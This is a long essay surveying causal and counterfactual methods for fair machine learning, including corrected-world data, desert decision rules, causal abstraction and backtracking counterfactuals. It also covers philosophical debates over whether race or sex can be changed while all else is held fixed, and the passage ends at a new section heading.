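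The team tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets. It reduced the average gap between men's and women's predicted credit risk from 0.112 to about zero. When they deliberately omitted an effect of gender on age from the causal graph, the method reduced a gap of 0.172 only to 0.036. They had built the simulated fair world by giving women the men's distributions, so the tests show that the method can recover such a world but don't show that this world is the right one. On 1,000 real German credit records, the correction helped young women most. One 22-year-old's predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

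In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) applied this method and a similar one to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. After either correction, the gap between the groups' predicted approvals fell from 19 percentage points to about 1. The models still ranked approved applications above refused ones about as well, scoring 0.712 and 0.713 compared with 0.716 before correction (0.5 would be chance).

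Leininger and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. But the later scores measure how well the model predicts corrected approvals, so they don't show that a fair model predicts actual approvals equally well. The corrected data also satisfied several fairness criteria that usually can't be met together, because the correction gave both groups the same underlying rate, which makes the criteria compatible. Leininger and colleagues say that equal rates are justified if the actual differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. The data cannot establish that condition, which is most of what a critic would dispute.

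A corrected world can also help assess individual complaints. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) subtract a person's prediction in the fair world from her prediction in the real one. Their fictional applicant, Amina, has a predicted repayment probability of 0.30 in the real world and 0.97 in the fair one, so her score is −0.67. They then split the score by causal route. The bank could argue that her degree subject and lack of a leadership role are legitimate reasons for a lower prediction, but part of the gap remains after accounting for both. The 95% confidence interval for her score, −0.90 to −0.55, reflects the uncertainty of estimating from limited data and could be just as narrow if the causal graph were wrong.

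### Predicting what people deserve

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, leave the applicant's file unchanged and correct only the decision. They suppose that each recorded decision has an unrecorded counterpart, the "desert decision", which is what the person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities. A model should predict the desert decision instead of the recorded one.

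The data don't record who was deserving, so the method estimates this using three main assumptions. First, people with the same relevant characteristics are equally likely to be deserving, whatever their group. Second, decision-makers err only by refusing deserving members of the disadvantaged group or accepting undeserving members of the advantaged group. Third, some variable predicts whether a person is deserving but doesn't affect how often these errors happen.

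Zhang and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names. The quality of the résumé is the third assumption's extra variable. Here is an example with invented interview rates:

| | Black-sounding name | White-sounding name | Deserved rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong résumé | 30% | 70% | 60% |
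| Weak résumé | 10% | 40% | 20% |

For Black-sounding names, the only errors are refusals of deserving applicants, and employers refuse the same share of them whether their résumés are strong or weak. Employers interviewed 30% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones, so strong applicants must deserve interviews three times as often. For White-sounding names, the only errors are interviews of undeserving applicants, again at the same rate for strong and weak résumés. Employers refused 30% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones, so the share who deserve refusal must be half as large among strong applicants. Both conditions hold only if 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones deserve interviews. Employers therefore refused half of the deserving Black applicants and interviewed a quarter of the undeserving White ones.

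This approach is ingenious and uses neither group as the reference, but its answer depends heavily on the assumptions. An employer who makes an exception for an outstanding Black applicant, but not for a merely good one, would violate the third assumption. Zhang and colleagues derive patterns that must appear in the data if the assumptions are true. For example, interview rates for White-sounding names must be at least as high as those for Black-sounding names at each level of quality. They point out that these patterns can all appear even when the assumptions are false, and they propose ways to check how much the results change when an assumption fails.

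The main moral judgement is which characteristics to treat as relevant. In a lending example, Zhang and colleagues use income, debt and past overdue payments. If redlining lowered an applicant's income or led her to miss payments, those effects still count against her as part of what she deserves. In the corrected world, the loan officer is fair today, but everything before the application happened as it did. An extension lets decision-makers add support for a disadvantaged group, but they must specify the amount themselves.

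### When fairness and accuracy coincide

When the injustice lies in who appears in the data, correcting the outcomes may be unnecessary. Anthis and Veitch prove in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the best counterfactually fair predictor for a biased dataset is also the most accurate predictor of any kind for the unbiased population.

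The theorem covers two kinds of selection. In the first, group membership and the features used for prediction both affect who enters the data. For example, a bank has repayment records only for its customers, and who becomes a customer may depend on both finances and group. Group and repayment can then be correlated among customers even if group has no effect on repayment. In the second, the outcome itself affects who enters the data, as when having a disease and being richer each make people more likely to have a lab test. For this second kind, the theorem also requires the outcome to be equally common in the dataset and the target population.

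In both cases the association between group and outcome must be "purely spurious", meaning that changing either would not affect the other. Group membership must also share no causes with the other variables, and no causal effects may cancel out exactly. Under these assumptions, the data determine the predictor, and the modeller judges that the population without selection is the right target.

The theorem does not cover mistakes in the recorded outcomes. If police record one group's crimes more often, the most accurate predictor depends on how the records were distorted. The theorem also does not cover redlining if growing up in a redlined neighbourhood made people less able to repay. The association between neighbourhood and repayment is then causal, so a lender that corrects only for who became a customer would still find it in the full population.

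## Can race or sex be changed while all else is held fixed?

Most of the methods described so far need an estimate of what a person's file would contain if her race or sex were different. American courts have asked for a similar comparison. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) recounts that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal diagrams these methods use, supports his theory of discrimination by citing *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court in that case said the central question is whether the employer would have done the same thing if the employee had been of a different race and all else had been the same. Philosophers who analyse causes as counterfactuals require the same comparison, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes as a difference in race and only race.

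It is hard to say what "all else" includes. Suppose an employer turns down a pregnant woman. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) asks what we should imagine when we imagine her as a man. Was she born male, or does the employer only believe she is a man? Is she now a pregnant man? If she had been born male, she wouldn't be pregnant, and she might have chosen another career and never applied. We would then be comparing two very different people, but counterfactual fairness was attractive because it compared a person with herself. If the employer only believes she is a man, the rest of her file stays the same, including her pregnancy.

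*Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes an experiment that followed the instruction literally, swapping every gendered word in some classic novels and changing nothing else. Pregnancy has no male equivalent, so the new *Gatsby* contains the line "The next April David had his little boy." Apparently such a line hardly affects reading the book. It would matter more in a hiring case, where the pregnancy may be the reason for the rejection.

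Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, draw the same distinction between being born a different sex and being of a different sex at the moment of application. They point out that if only the moment of application matters, a model should leave grades and test scores unchanged, because the applicant earned them earlier. The woman who scored 62 on the invented entrance test would still have a 62 if the school merely took her for a member of the other group. The earlier calculation gave 70 because it changed what happened to her before the test. Counterfactual fairness therefore usually concerns a whole life, and so does a corrected world. For an audit of one employer, changing race or sex at the moment of application is enough.

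### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland wrote that causes are "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments" in experiments. He later said that causes are experiences people undergo, not attributes they possess. (The reference notes *Causes* collect both statements.) Taking a drug is an experience, but if race is an attribute, then on Holland's view the question "What would he have earned if he had been White?" has no answer.

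Holland and his colleague Donald Rubin condensed this into the motto "no causation without manipulation". As Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation*, the analyst only has to identify an intervention that someone could hypothetically carry out, and Holland accepts that physical or ethical obstacles may prevent anyone from ever doing so.

Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour replied in a 2014 commentary titled "Race and Sex Are Causes". Like Pearl and others, they hold that something can be a cause even if we cannot manipulate it. Nobody can move the Moon, for instance, but it still causes tides. This seems right, and it answers the objection that no laboratory can change a person's race. But we know fairly exactly what would be different if the Moon were gone. Holland's requirement that the intervention be specified still applies, and it is hard to meet for race.

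Kusner and colleagues try to answer this objection. They think it is counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes, since unfairness is real only if plausible causal chains run from race to outcomes. In their view, an intervention on race is shorthand for several more specific interventions, each of which may be possible individually even if nobody could carry them all out together. They also point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which they interpret as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception". These defences are quite different and support different counterfactuals.

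### Race as a treatment

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist at Yale, thinks the debate about manipulation misses the main problem. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a model common in law and social science that treats race like a drug in a trial. Researchers imagine giving different races to otherwise identical people, neighbourhoods or schools, and call the difference in treatment discrimination. She argues that this model is wrong about what discrimination is, whether or not anyone could run the trial.

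Suppose a Black neighbourhood in a redlined city were made White but kept its house prices, its lack of bank branches and the motorway through the middle. It might not count as a White neighbourhood in that city, because those conditions are much of what lenders and residents had in mind when they called a neighbourhood Black.

Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. She argues that identifying an action as discriminatory requires an account of the social meanings and practices that make up the category, and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings. A measured difference between two matched files can't provide either. One could accept this and still run the comparison to find out whether an employer answers the same letter differently under a different name, then use a moral theory to evaluate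 the result.

### Choice of department at Berkeley

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turned this into an objection to causal diagrams in particular. They return to the Berkeley admissions data. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within departments, it accepted women at roughly the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher rate.

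The usual explanation is that more of the women applied to departments with high rejection rates, and two invented departments are enough to reproduce the totals. Mathematics accepts 60% of its applicants and history accepts 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to mathematics, the university accepts 44% of men and 35% of women. A causal model of this has two equations:

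Department = f(Sex)

Admission = g(Sex, Department)

The direct effect of sex, with department held fixed, is zero. The indirect effect of giving women the departments that men choose accounts for all 9 points. Pearl equates intentional discrimination with the direct effect, so on his account this university did not intentionally discriminate.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the split has no clear meaning. Their argument can be set out in five steps.

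1. The split relies on modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay as they are. The modeller sends women to mathematics at the men's rate and assumes that the admissions equation still holds.
2. That assumption makes sense only if sex and choice of department are separate things, one of which causes the other.
3. The "sex" that matters for discrimination is a social status. Part of having that status, in that setting, was that people expected women to study some subjects and men to study others. Choice of department therefore stands in a constitutive relation to sex, meaning that one is part of what the other is, as opposed to its cause or effect.
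4. Changing the pattern of applications then changes what it means to be a woman there, and also what it means to study mathematics. The modeller has no grounds for assuming that committees would respond to either as they did before.
5. So there is no "sex on its own" whose direct effect the modeller could isolate by holding department fixed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the second and third steps with religion. If someone wants the effect of being Catholic apart from Sunday Mass, the authority of the Pope and belief in the resurrection, it's unclear what would be left to have an effect. A modular model would also imply that if every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a temple, Catholicism would remain what it is today and keep all its other effects. Their claim is about the religion as a whole, so they accept that a particular Catholic can reject the Pope and skip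 Mass for years.

Earlier critics of modularity argued that in some systems, such as the flow of gas through a carburettor, no one can change one relationship without disturbing the others. Pearl replied that a modeller doesn't need a physical way to do this and can simply stipulate that one part stops. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that this may turn a social category into something else, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom becomes something you can't go on calculating with the properties of water.

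The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. This is irrational and may be wrong, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because attached earlobes have no social meaning in our society. It would become that kind of wrong if people with attached earlobes were widely expected to study history and avoid mathematics. They conclude that sex is a category worth protecting because of its supposed effects, and that those effects are therefore part of what sex is.

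The example shows that the wrongness of discrimination depends on a wider pattern, but it is less clear whether that pattern is part of the variable. Shouting "fire" is much worse in a full theatre than in an empty one, but the audience isn't part of the shout. A defender of causal models could define the variable as the sex recorded on the form and treat everyone's expectations as background.

This defence works as long as the background doesn't change. If one woman applies to mathematics instead of history, mathematics is still a male subject and the committee's attitudes are the same as last year, so the equations remain a reasonable guide. If all women apply at the men's rate, the expectations themselves will probably change, and records from the 1970s contain no evidence of how committees would have behaved in that case. A corrected world involves changes of this larger kind. The modularity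 objection is therefore stronger against corrected worlds than against audits, even for someone who thinks choice of department is an ordinary effect of sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt that the answer would be useful if we had it. They ask why how women would be treated in a world where equal numbers of men and women apply to mathematics should settle whether Berkeley discriminates in ours, where mathematics is "a male-y thing". Kusner and colleagues, by contrast, use a simplified model of the same case in which sex affects admission only through the choice of course. They judge women's lower admission rate acceptable if that choice was under the applicant's control, because they say free will then overrides whatever cultural background led to the difference. Both descriptions predict the same admissions figures, so we cannot use those figures to choose between them.

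### What race would have to be

To change someone's race in a model, we must first decide what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider three views in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. People who hold a biological view sort humans into a few races by inherited features such as skin colour and hair texture. Sceptics say nothing fits the concept, so there are no races. Constructivists say that historical events and political power created racial groups, and that we should keep the concept because we need it to oppose injustice.

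Counterfactual fairness can't rely on scepticism about race, because if race isn't real, there is nothing to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that it can't easily rely on constructivism either, because constructivists treat race as real but tied to the struggle against injustice, and it arguably can't be varied separately from that struggle. The biological view remains, but few people who build fair predictors would want to defend it, and Kasirzadeh and Smart consider it scientifically outdated. They also reject the appeal to "race perception", because we would have to know what race is before we could know what someone perceives. They suspect that Kusner and colleagues adopted the idea because it suits causal modelling.

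Kasirzadeh and Smart dismiss constructivism rather quickly. Marriage is also a social construction, but "if she had married him, she would have inherited the house" may be plainly true. Race is harder because it affects people from birth and in almost every part of life, not simply because societies created it. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not ask developers to give up counterfactuals altogether, but they list questions to answer first, including whom the developers consulted about what race is and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

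In *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, Rehill (2023) proposes a counterfactually fair method but concedes that a variable problematic enough to need protecting is probably also hard to define, to measure and to imagine changed.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

One way around the problem is to study the effects of perceived race, as Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011. The treatment then happens when a decision-maker forms an impression of the applicant, and an experimenter can control that impression without changing the applicant. The résumé experiment that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed works this way, and employers in it called back applicants with White-sounding names considerably more often.

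Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, report that most of the causal inference literature now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it. They argue that testing for this effect still depends on a theory of what race is and a norm of fair treatment. For example, a name that sounds Black to an employer may also suggest that the applicant's parents were poor. If the employer reacts to that, the experimenter has to decide whether the association with poverty is part of how race works or a flaw in the experiment. Researchers who consider it part of how race works will leave it in, while those who consider it a flaw will look for names that suggest the same parental income.

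Kohler-Hausmann's 2019 article begins with a simpler dispute about perception. In a North Carolina case, an expert had estimated how often Hispanic drivers broke traffic laws, but the judge did not believe that the expert could identify Hispanic drivers by looking at them.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, builds this dependence on theory into the method. In his account, an audit manipulates a signal for race, such as a name, not race itself. What counts as a signal for race is partly a sociological question and partly a moral one. Once researchers have answered it, they can use an ordinary causal test. Weinberger considers this compatible with social constructivism, and it does seem to answer Kasirzadeh and Smart, since researchers can change a name on a letter without assuming that race is biological. Changing the name also leaves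 the rest of society as it was, so the Berkeley argument has much less force against this method.

However, these replies work only for audits. Kilbertus notes that randomising names changes a proxy and does not account for discrimination that applicants experienced earlier. In the redlining example, the lender's score depends only on the resources of the borrower's childhood neighbourhood. An auditor who changed the race on the Black borrower's file would get 650 both times and find nothing wrong, although the policy lowered her score by 30 points. Someone who wants to train a model on the missing 30 points needs a counterfactual about where she grew up.

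### Changing one part at a time

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of components such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and suggested that researchers study components they can vary. An employer notices some of these in an interview, while others, such as neighbourhood, shape a person for decades beforehand.

The study of families who moved, by Bakker and colleagues, estimates how growing up somewhere else would have affected children's later repayment, without requiring anyone to imagine a change of race. Describing a world without past injustice requires evidence of this kind about people's life histories.

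Neighbourhood is still only one component of race. To estimate how the world would be without the injustice, the modeller has to decide which components to change and then combine their effects. Adding the effects up assumes that each component works the same way whatever happens to the others, which is modularity again. But a better neighbourhood might help a child more, for example, if employers there had stopped throwing away her applications. The evidence also comes from individual families moving between cities that stayed much as they were. If every family that redlining affected had lived somewhere else, the places would have been different too.

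Kusner and colleagues treat race as shorthand for several specific interventions, which amounts to changing many sticks at once. Theirs is the only one of these replies that could support a counterfactual about a whole life. It works perfectly in the toy redlining model, because race matters there only through the policy. "If she had been White" then means "if the policy had treated her family as it treated White families", which gives 700. That is higher than the 680 she would get without the policy, because the policy also favours White families.

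For real people, someone has to specify everything that would change along with race or sex. "If she had been a man" might mean a different name, different schooling, different treatment by past employers and no pregnancy, or only some of these. The dataset's single column for sex doesn't show which changes are meant. Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has since worked on an alternative that holds race or sex fixed and varies the initial conditions (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024, *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*).

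### People who would never have applied

Even if everyone agreed on the list, the data might not support the answer. Fawkes and colleagues argue this without questioning causal models themselves. They grant that sex at birth is close to random, so a whole country resembles a large randomized trial. If the men had been born female, they would on average have turned out like the country's women.

Training data rarely covers a whole country. The law school data includes only people who reached law school. Most models in this literature assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute and that the background factors are independent of it. For law school applicants, these assumptions imply that if the male applicants had been born female, they would look just like the female applicants, and all of them would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam. Fawkes and colleagues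 doubt this for today's applicants and think it almost certainly false for those in the 1950s.

The error can hurt the people the correction is meant to help. Suppose a disability halves the time someone can study. A person who has it and still gets the grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding candidate without it. The standard model compares applicants with the disability to ordinary applicants without it, so a predictor that is fair under this model rates that person as average.

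Fawkes and colleagues can prove that the standard model fails in one case, the income dataset that Nabi and Shpitser used, which comes from the American census. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. For the standard model to give the right counterfactuals, this ratio would have to hold for every kind of file. A woman's chance of inclusion would then be 0.48 times what it would have been if she had been born male, so it could be at most 48%. But the compilers kept everyone in the census who met a few fixed conditions, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who met them was certain to be included.

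A predictor built on such a model still satisfies demographic parity in the data it was fitted to, but according to Fawkes and colleagues, it guarantees nothing more and loses its causal interpretation. A modeller could instead let the background factors depend on sex, but how they depend on it can't be learned from the data. Even the average counterfactual for each group would then have to come from outside the data.

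Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this analysis because they are unwilling to grant its starting assumption. Race at birth is far from random. In America it is correlated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. Whether "if she had been born White" should change those as well depends on whether they are part of what race is, which is the dispute with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Kusner and colleagues' advice to protect the mother's race too doesn't settle it, because the mother's race is correlated with the same things one generation earlier, and going back to the grandmother raises the same problem.

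## Can a socially constructed category have a definite counterfactual?

If choice of department is part of what it is to be a woman at Berkeley, a modeller can't change an applicant's sex while keeping her department fixed. Several researchers accept that sex and race are socially constructed but don't conclude that they have no counterfactuals. Each tries to define the counterfactuals by giving up a different part of the usual method.

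### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard, in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), treat race as a high-level summary of lower-level features. They illustrate this with a bird that is trained to peck at red and pecks at a scarlet tile. A detailed model records each tile's exact shade, while a coarse model records only whether each tile is red. The tile's redness can't change while its shade stays the same, but it still makes sense to say that the bird pecked because the tile was red. "Because it was scarlet" would be too specific, since the bird would have pecked at crimson too.

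An alignment specifies which low-level values count as which high-level value. Here scarlet and crimson count as red, and blue and green count as not red. Causal consistency is the requirement that the two models agree about interventions. If τ translates from the detailed model to the coarse one, then for every low-level setting s,

τ(result of setting s in the detailed model) = result of setting τ(s) in the coarse model

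So painting a tile crimson and watching the bird must give the same result as setting the colour to "red" in the coarse model. If the bird pecks at both crimson and scarlet and ignores blue and green, the models are consistent, and "If the blue tile had been red, the bird would have pecked" is true even though no shade is specified. If the bird pecks only at scarlet, the models are inconsistent, and the sentence has no definite truth value until someone specifies a shade.

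In a résumé audit, the detailed model contains facts such as the applicant's name, address and school, and the coarse model contains only race and whether the employer calls back. Suppose the alignment between the models counts names alone as making up race, and an employer calls back 10% of applicants with any White-sounding name and 6% of those with any Black-sounding name. (These figures are invented.) The models are then consistent, and changing an applicant's race from White to Black lowers the callback rate by 4 points. But if the employer calls back 4% of applicants named DeShawn and 8% of those named Jamal, changing Connor's race lowers the rate by either 6 points or 2, depending on which name replaces his. An experimenter who reports the average of 4 has also assumed that the two names should count equally.

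This framework answers the modularity objection well because whatever makes up race goes inside the race variable, so nobody has to change race while holding its parts fixed. It also shows where people disagree about Berkeley. In the version with two invented departments, a modeller who thinks department is an effect of sex keeps it as a separate variable and finds that sex has no direct effect on admission. A modeller who thinks department is part of sex includes it in the alignment for sex. Her coarse model then has only sex and admission, and the whole 9-point gap counts as the effect of sex.

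However, that coarse model is not consistent in the strict sense. "Woman" covers applicants to mathematics and history, whose chances of admission are very different. The model gives the women's overall admission rate only if the modeller also specifies what share of them choose each department. One change in sex or race corresponds to many possible changes in the details, and unless they all lead to the same result, someone has to choose among them or weight them. Mossé and colleagues also accept that people can challenge the alignment itself on moral as well as empirical grounds.

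### Letting other features vary with race

Those weights are central to Leavitt's (2026) proposal in *Which Effect of Race?*. He denies that an effect of race must hold all else equal. His main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge an arrestee after reading a file that gives the person's race, prior record and place of arrest. As in a résumé audit, the counterfactual is about the decision-maker, who could have read a different person's file.

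Let y(z, v) be the average response of prosecutors to a file with race z (1 for Black, 0 for White) and other features v. The all-else-equal effect compares files that differ only in race and averages the differences using one set of weights, ρ:

Σ [y(1, v) − y(0, v)] ρ(v)

The within-race effect gives each group its own weights, q₁ and q₀, which reflect how common each combination of features is within that group:

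Σ y(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ y(0, v) q₀(v)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 40% of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. Brownsville accounts for 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of White arrestees, and the rest are arrested on the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is 56% − 44%, or 12 percentage points. Mixed effects fall between these extremes, holding some features fixed and letting others vary. For example, one might hold prior record fixed because it seems a legitimate reason to charge someone, but let neighbourhood vary between the groups as it actually does.

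The 12-point gap is a causal effect as long as chance decides which prosecutor reads which file. Otherwise, it might arise because stricter prosecutors handle Brownsville. Leavitt proves that credible results don't require race to be independent of everything else in the file, although researchers usually make it so because they believe it is necessary. If every prosecutor has the same chance of getting each kind of file, and every relevant kind appears, the same experiment gives unbiased estimates of all these effects. Making race independent of the other features only selects the all-else-equal effect, because researchers tend to take their weights from the experiment's design.

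He demonstrates the difference with data from an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024). Hispanic adults in the United States heard a campaign speech by a fictional politician, introduced as either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

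For the weights, Leavitt used real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of Anglo candidates who used this accent | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic candidates who used this accent | 17% | 83% |

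Within each accent, the candidate's ethnicity makes almost no difference, so the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). With each group's own weights, the Hispanic candidate averages about 0.60 and the Anglo candidate about 0.50, giving a within-race effect of 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15).

Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates, but because of how those candidates typically speak. Someone else could read the same table as showing a preference for native Spanish, since an Anglo candidate with a native accent gets the full benefit. Which description is better depends on whether speaking native Spanish is part of being Hispanic or something that often goes with it, and the ratings can't settle that.

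The all-else-equal result also depends on leaving out the English speeches. Zárate and colleagues found that listeners preferred the Hispanic candidate when both candidates spoke English. Leavitt estimates this preference at 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20) among listeners whose perception of the candidate's ethnicity depended on the name and label. These listeners are about 86% of the total, so the average effect across all listeners is about 0.12. If all three speeches counted equally, the all-else-equal effect would be roughly 0.04 instead of −0.01. A researcher who holds all else equal therefore still has to choose which conditions to average over.

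Another result from the experiment supports the view that people perceive ethnicity partly through other features. When the candidate labelled White spoke native Spanish, 35% of listeners took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. A researcher interested in perceived ethnicity can choose the label but not everything listeners infer from it, so the effect she measures may be a mixture of effects she didn't choose.

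The within-race effect has a serious limitation for someone designing a corrected world, because its weights describe the groups as they are now. If segregation is why more Black arrestees come from Brownsville, q₁ includes the result of segregation. The effect measures how prosecutors respond to that result, but not where people would have lived without segregation.

### Changing the background and keeping the laws

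Bynum and colleagues use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation in the model and suppose that the background factors were different. This is roughly the reverse of Lewis's standard method, which keeps the past fixed and allows a small miracle. Because backtracking overrides no equation, it doesn't need modularity. Bynum and colleagues hold a person's race or sex fixed and ask what different background would explain a different outcome for her.

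In their hiring example, a firm makes offers to all majority applicants but only to minority applicants whose qualification scores exceed a threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. A minority applicant with a score of −0.5 gets no offer. If she had received one while still in the minority and under the same rule, her score must have been above 0.

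How far above 0 her score would have been depends on which alternative backgrounds the modeller considers and how much weight each gets. Bynum and colleagues call this choice the backtracking conditional. If her possible scores follow the general population's distribution, her expected score given an offer is 0.80. If they follow a bell curve centred on her actual score of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.64. If the modeller chooses the smallest change that would get her an offer, her score is just above 0.

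A majority applicant who also scored −0.5 has an offer and would have one with any score. The method can therefore detect that the firm demands more from minority applicants, and no one needs to imagine the woman as a member of the majority.

The modeller must also decide which features count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues tested several predictors on the law school data. When they counted only the background factors behind students' exam scores and earlier grades, a counterfactually fair predictor passed their test, and so did a random one. When they added the exam scores themselves, every predictor failed, because no predictor can equalise scores that already differ between groups. After a similar result in simulated hiring data, they conclude that fairness would require changing the process that produced the imbalance. Someone who thinks the difference in exam scores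 is morally acceptable can leave the scores out, and a suitable predictor will pass.

The same freedom causes trouble in the toy redlining model. The Black borrower has a score of 650, and removing the policy raises it to 680. To backtrack, we suppose that her score is 680 and her race is unchanged, then work out which background conditions would explain that score. One explanation is that the policy was never in force (P = 0) and her family's other circumstances were as they are (U = 8). Another is that the policy was in force (P = 1) but her family had better circumstances (U = 11). Both give her 8 units of neighbourhood resources. In the second explanation, the injustice still happens and her family has enough to make up for it, and only the modeller's choice of which backgrounds to consider can exclude it. If the modeller had written the policy into the equations without a variable for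 it, backtracking couldn't remove the policy, because backtracking doesn't change the equations.

### Does the moral choice ever end?

Leavitt took the prosecutor example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who use it to argue that no comparison of files is neutral. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of two people arrested in Brownsville, one Black and one White. The location is the same, but only the White arrestee's presence there is unexpected. A record with no prior arrests likewise means something different for a member of a heavily policed group. Making the files alike in one respect makes them differ in another, so choosing which respect matters is, in their words, "an irreducibly normative exercise".

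Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, in which prosecutors charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, but noted that the study did not measure the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination, such as biased arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that those effects can't be set aside so easily, because earlier arrests helped create the associations that prosecutors now have with race.

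Suppose prosecutors charged White arrestees more often than Black arrestees with identical files. This might be discrimination against White people, or the prosecutors might be allowing for the fact that police arrest Black people more readily, which makes the same number of prior arrests weaker evidence against a Black arrestee. Deciding between these descriptions requires a view about how prosecutors ought to treat the two files.

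An essay in Phenomenal World considers confining the moral judgement to a single step, in which some causal pathways are labelled fair and others unfair, but points out that Kohler-Hausmann's challenge also applies to the variables and arrows that make up the pathways. *Racial difference and difference-making* (Hu, 2026) describes an underlying tension between most scholars' view that social differences define race and leading accounts of causation, which say that a cause makes a difference when conditions are otherwise equal. Leavitt counts Hu's article *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, which the philosophers' directory PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, among works that say inquiry into the effects of race can't be separated from moral inquiry.

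Leavitt answers that moral judgement belongs in choosing which effect to estimate, and that estimating it is an ordinary statistical problem. This seems right but incomplete. Given the ratings and the weights, the within-race effect in the campaign experiment is 0.10 whatever anyone thinks about ethnicity. His definitions can also accommodate the point about Brownsville, because they concern a prosecutor's response to a whole file, and the same place of arrest can affect the response to two files differently.

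But the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Neither thinks the data can determine which comparison to use. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to researchers who choose a comparison for moral reasons and present it as a requirement of statistics, not to empirical studies of discrimination in general. Leavitt has much the same complaint.

### Training on one answer from a family

Causal abstraction gives a single counterfactual when every low-level version of the change leads to the same result. That may be true of a bird and a coloured tile, but it is unlikely to be true of race in a loan file. Leavitt deliberately defines a family of effects. A backtracking counterfactual is usually a range of possible backgrounds, and the range depends on which backtracking conditional is used.

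This need not be a problem for a study. Leavitt suggests that researchers could report several effects together, so that readers can see how far a finding of discrimination depends on the conception of race used. Doing the same in a training set is harder, because the usual kind of model requires one label for each file.

Averaging the answers doesn't avoid the choice, because in Leavitt's framework the average of the all-else-equal and within-race effects uses another mixed set of weights. For the campaign experiment, the average would be about 0.045. That corresponds to a comparison in which roughly 28% of Anglo candidates spoke with a native accent, and nobody has given a reason to care about that comparison.

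A designer could instead find out which decisions depend on the choice of counterfactual. In the toy redlining model, the Black borrower's score is 680 if the modeller removes the policy and 700 if the modeller switches her race. A lender that approves everyone above 660 would lend to her either way, so it doesn't need to settle which counterfactual is right in her case. With a cutoff of 690, the choice would determine whether she gets the loan. The lender could train a separate model on each counterfactual's labels, automate the decisions on which the models agree, and have people review the others. This would show how many applicants the disagreement affects, but only for the counterfactuals it included.

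If the lender wants a single model for every applicant, its designers have to choose one counterfactual from the family and defend the choice. They should also record it, because the phrase "what would have happened if race had made no difference" does not specify which one they chose. Two lenders could both use that phrase, calculate correctly and still approve different people.

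## Is it better to remove the injustice than to change the attribute?

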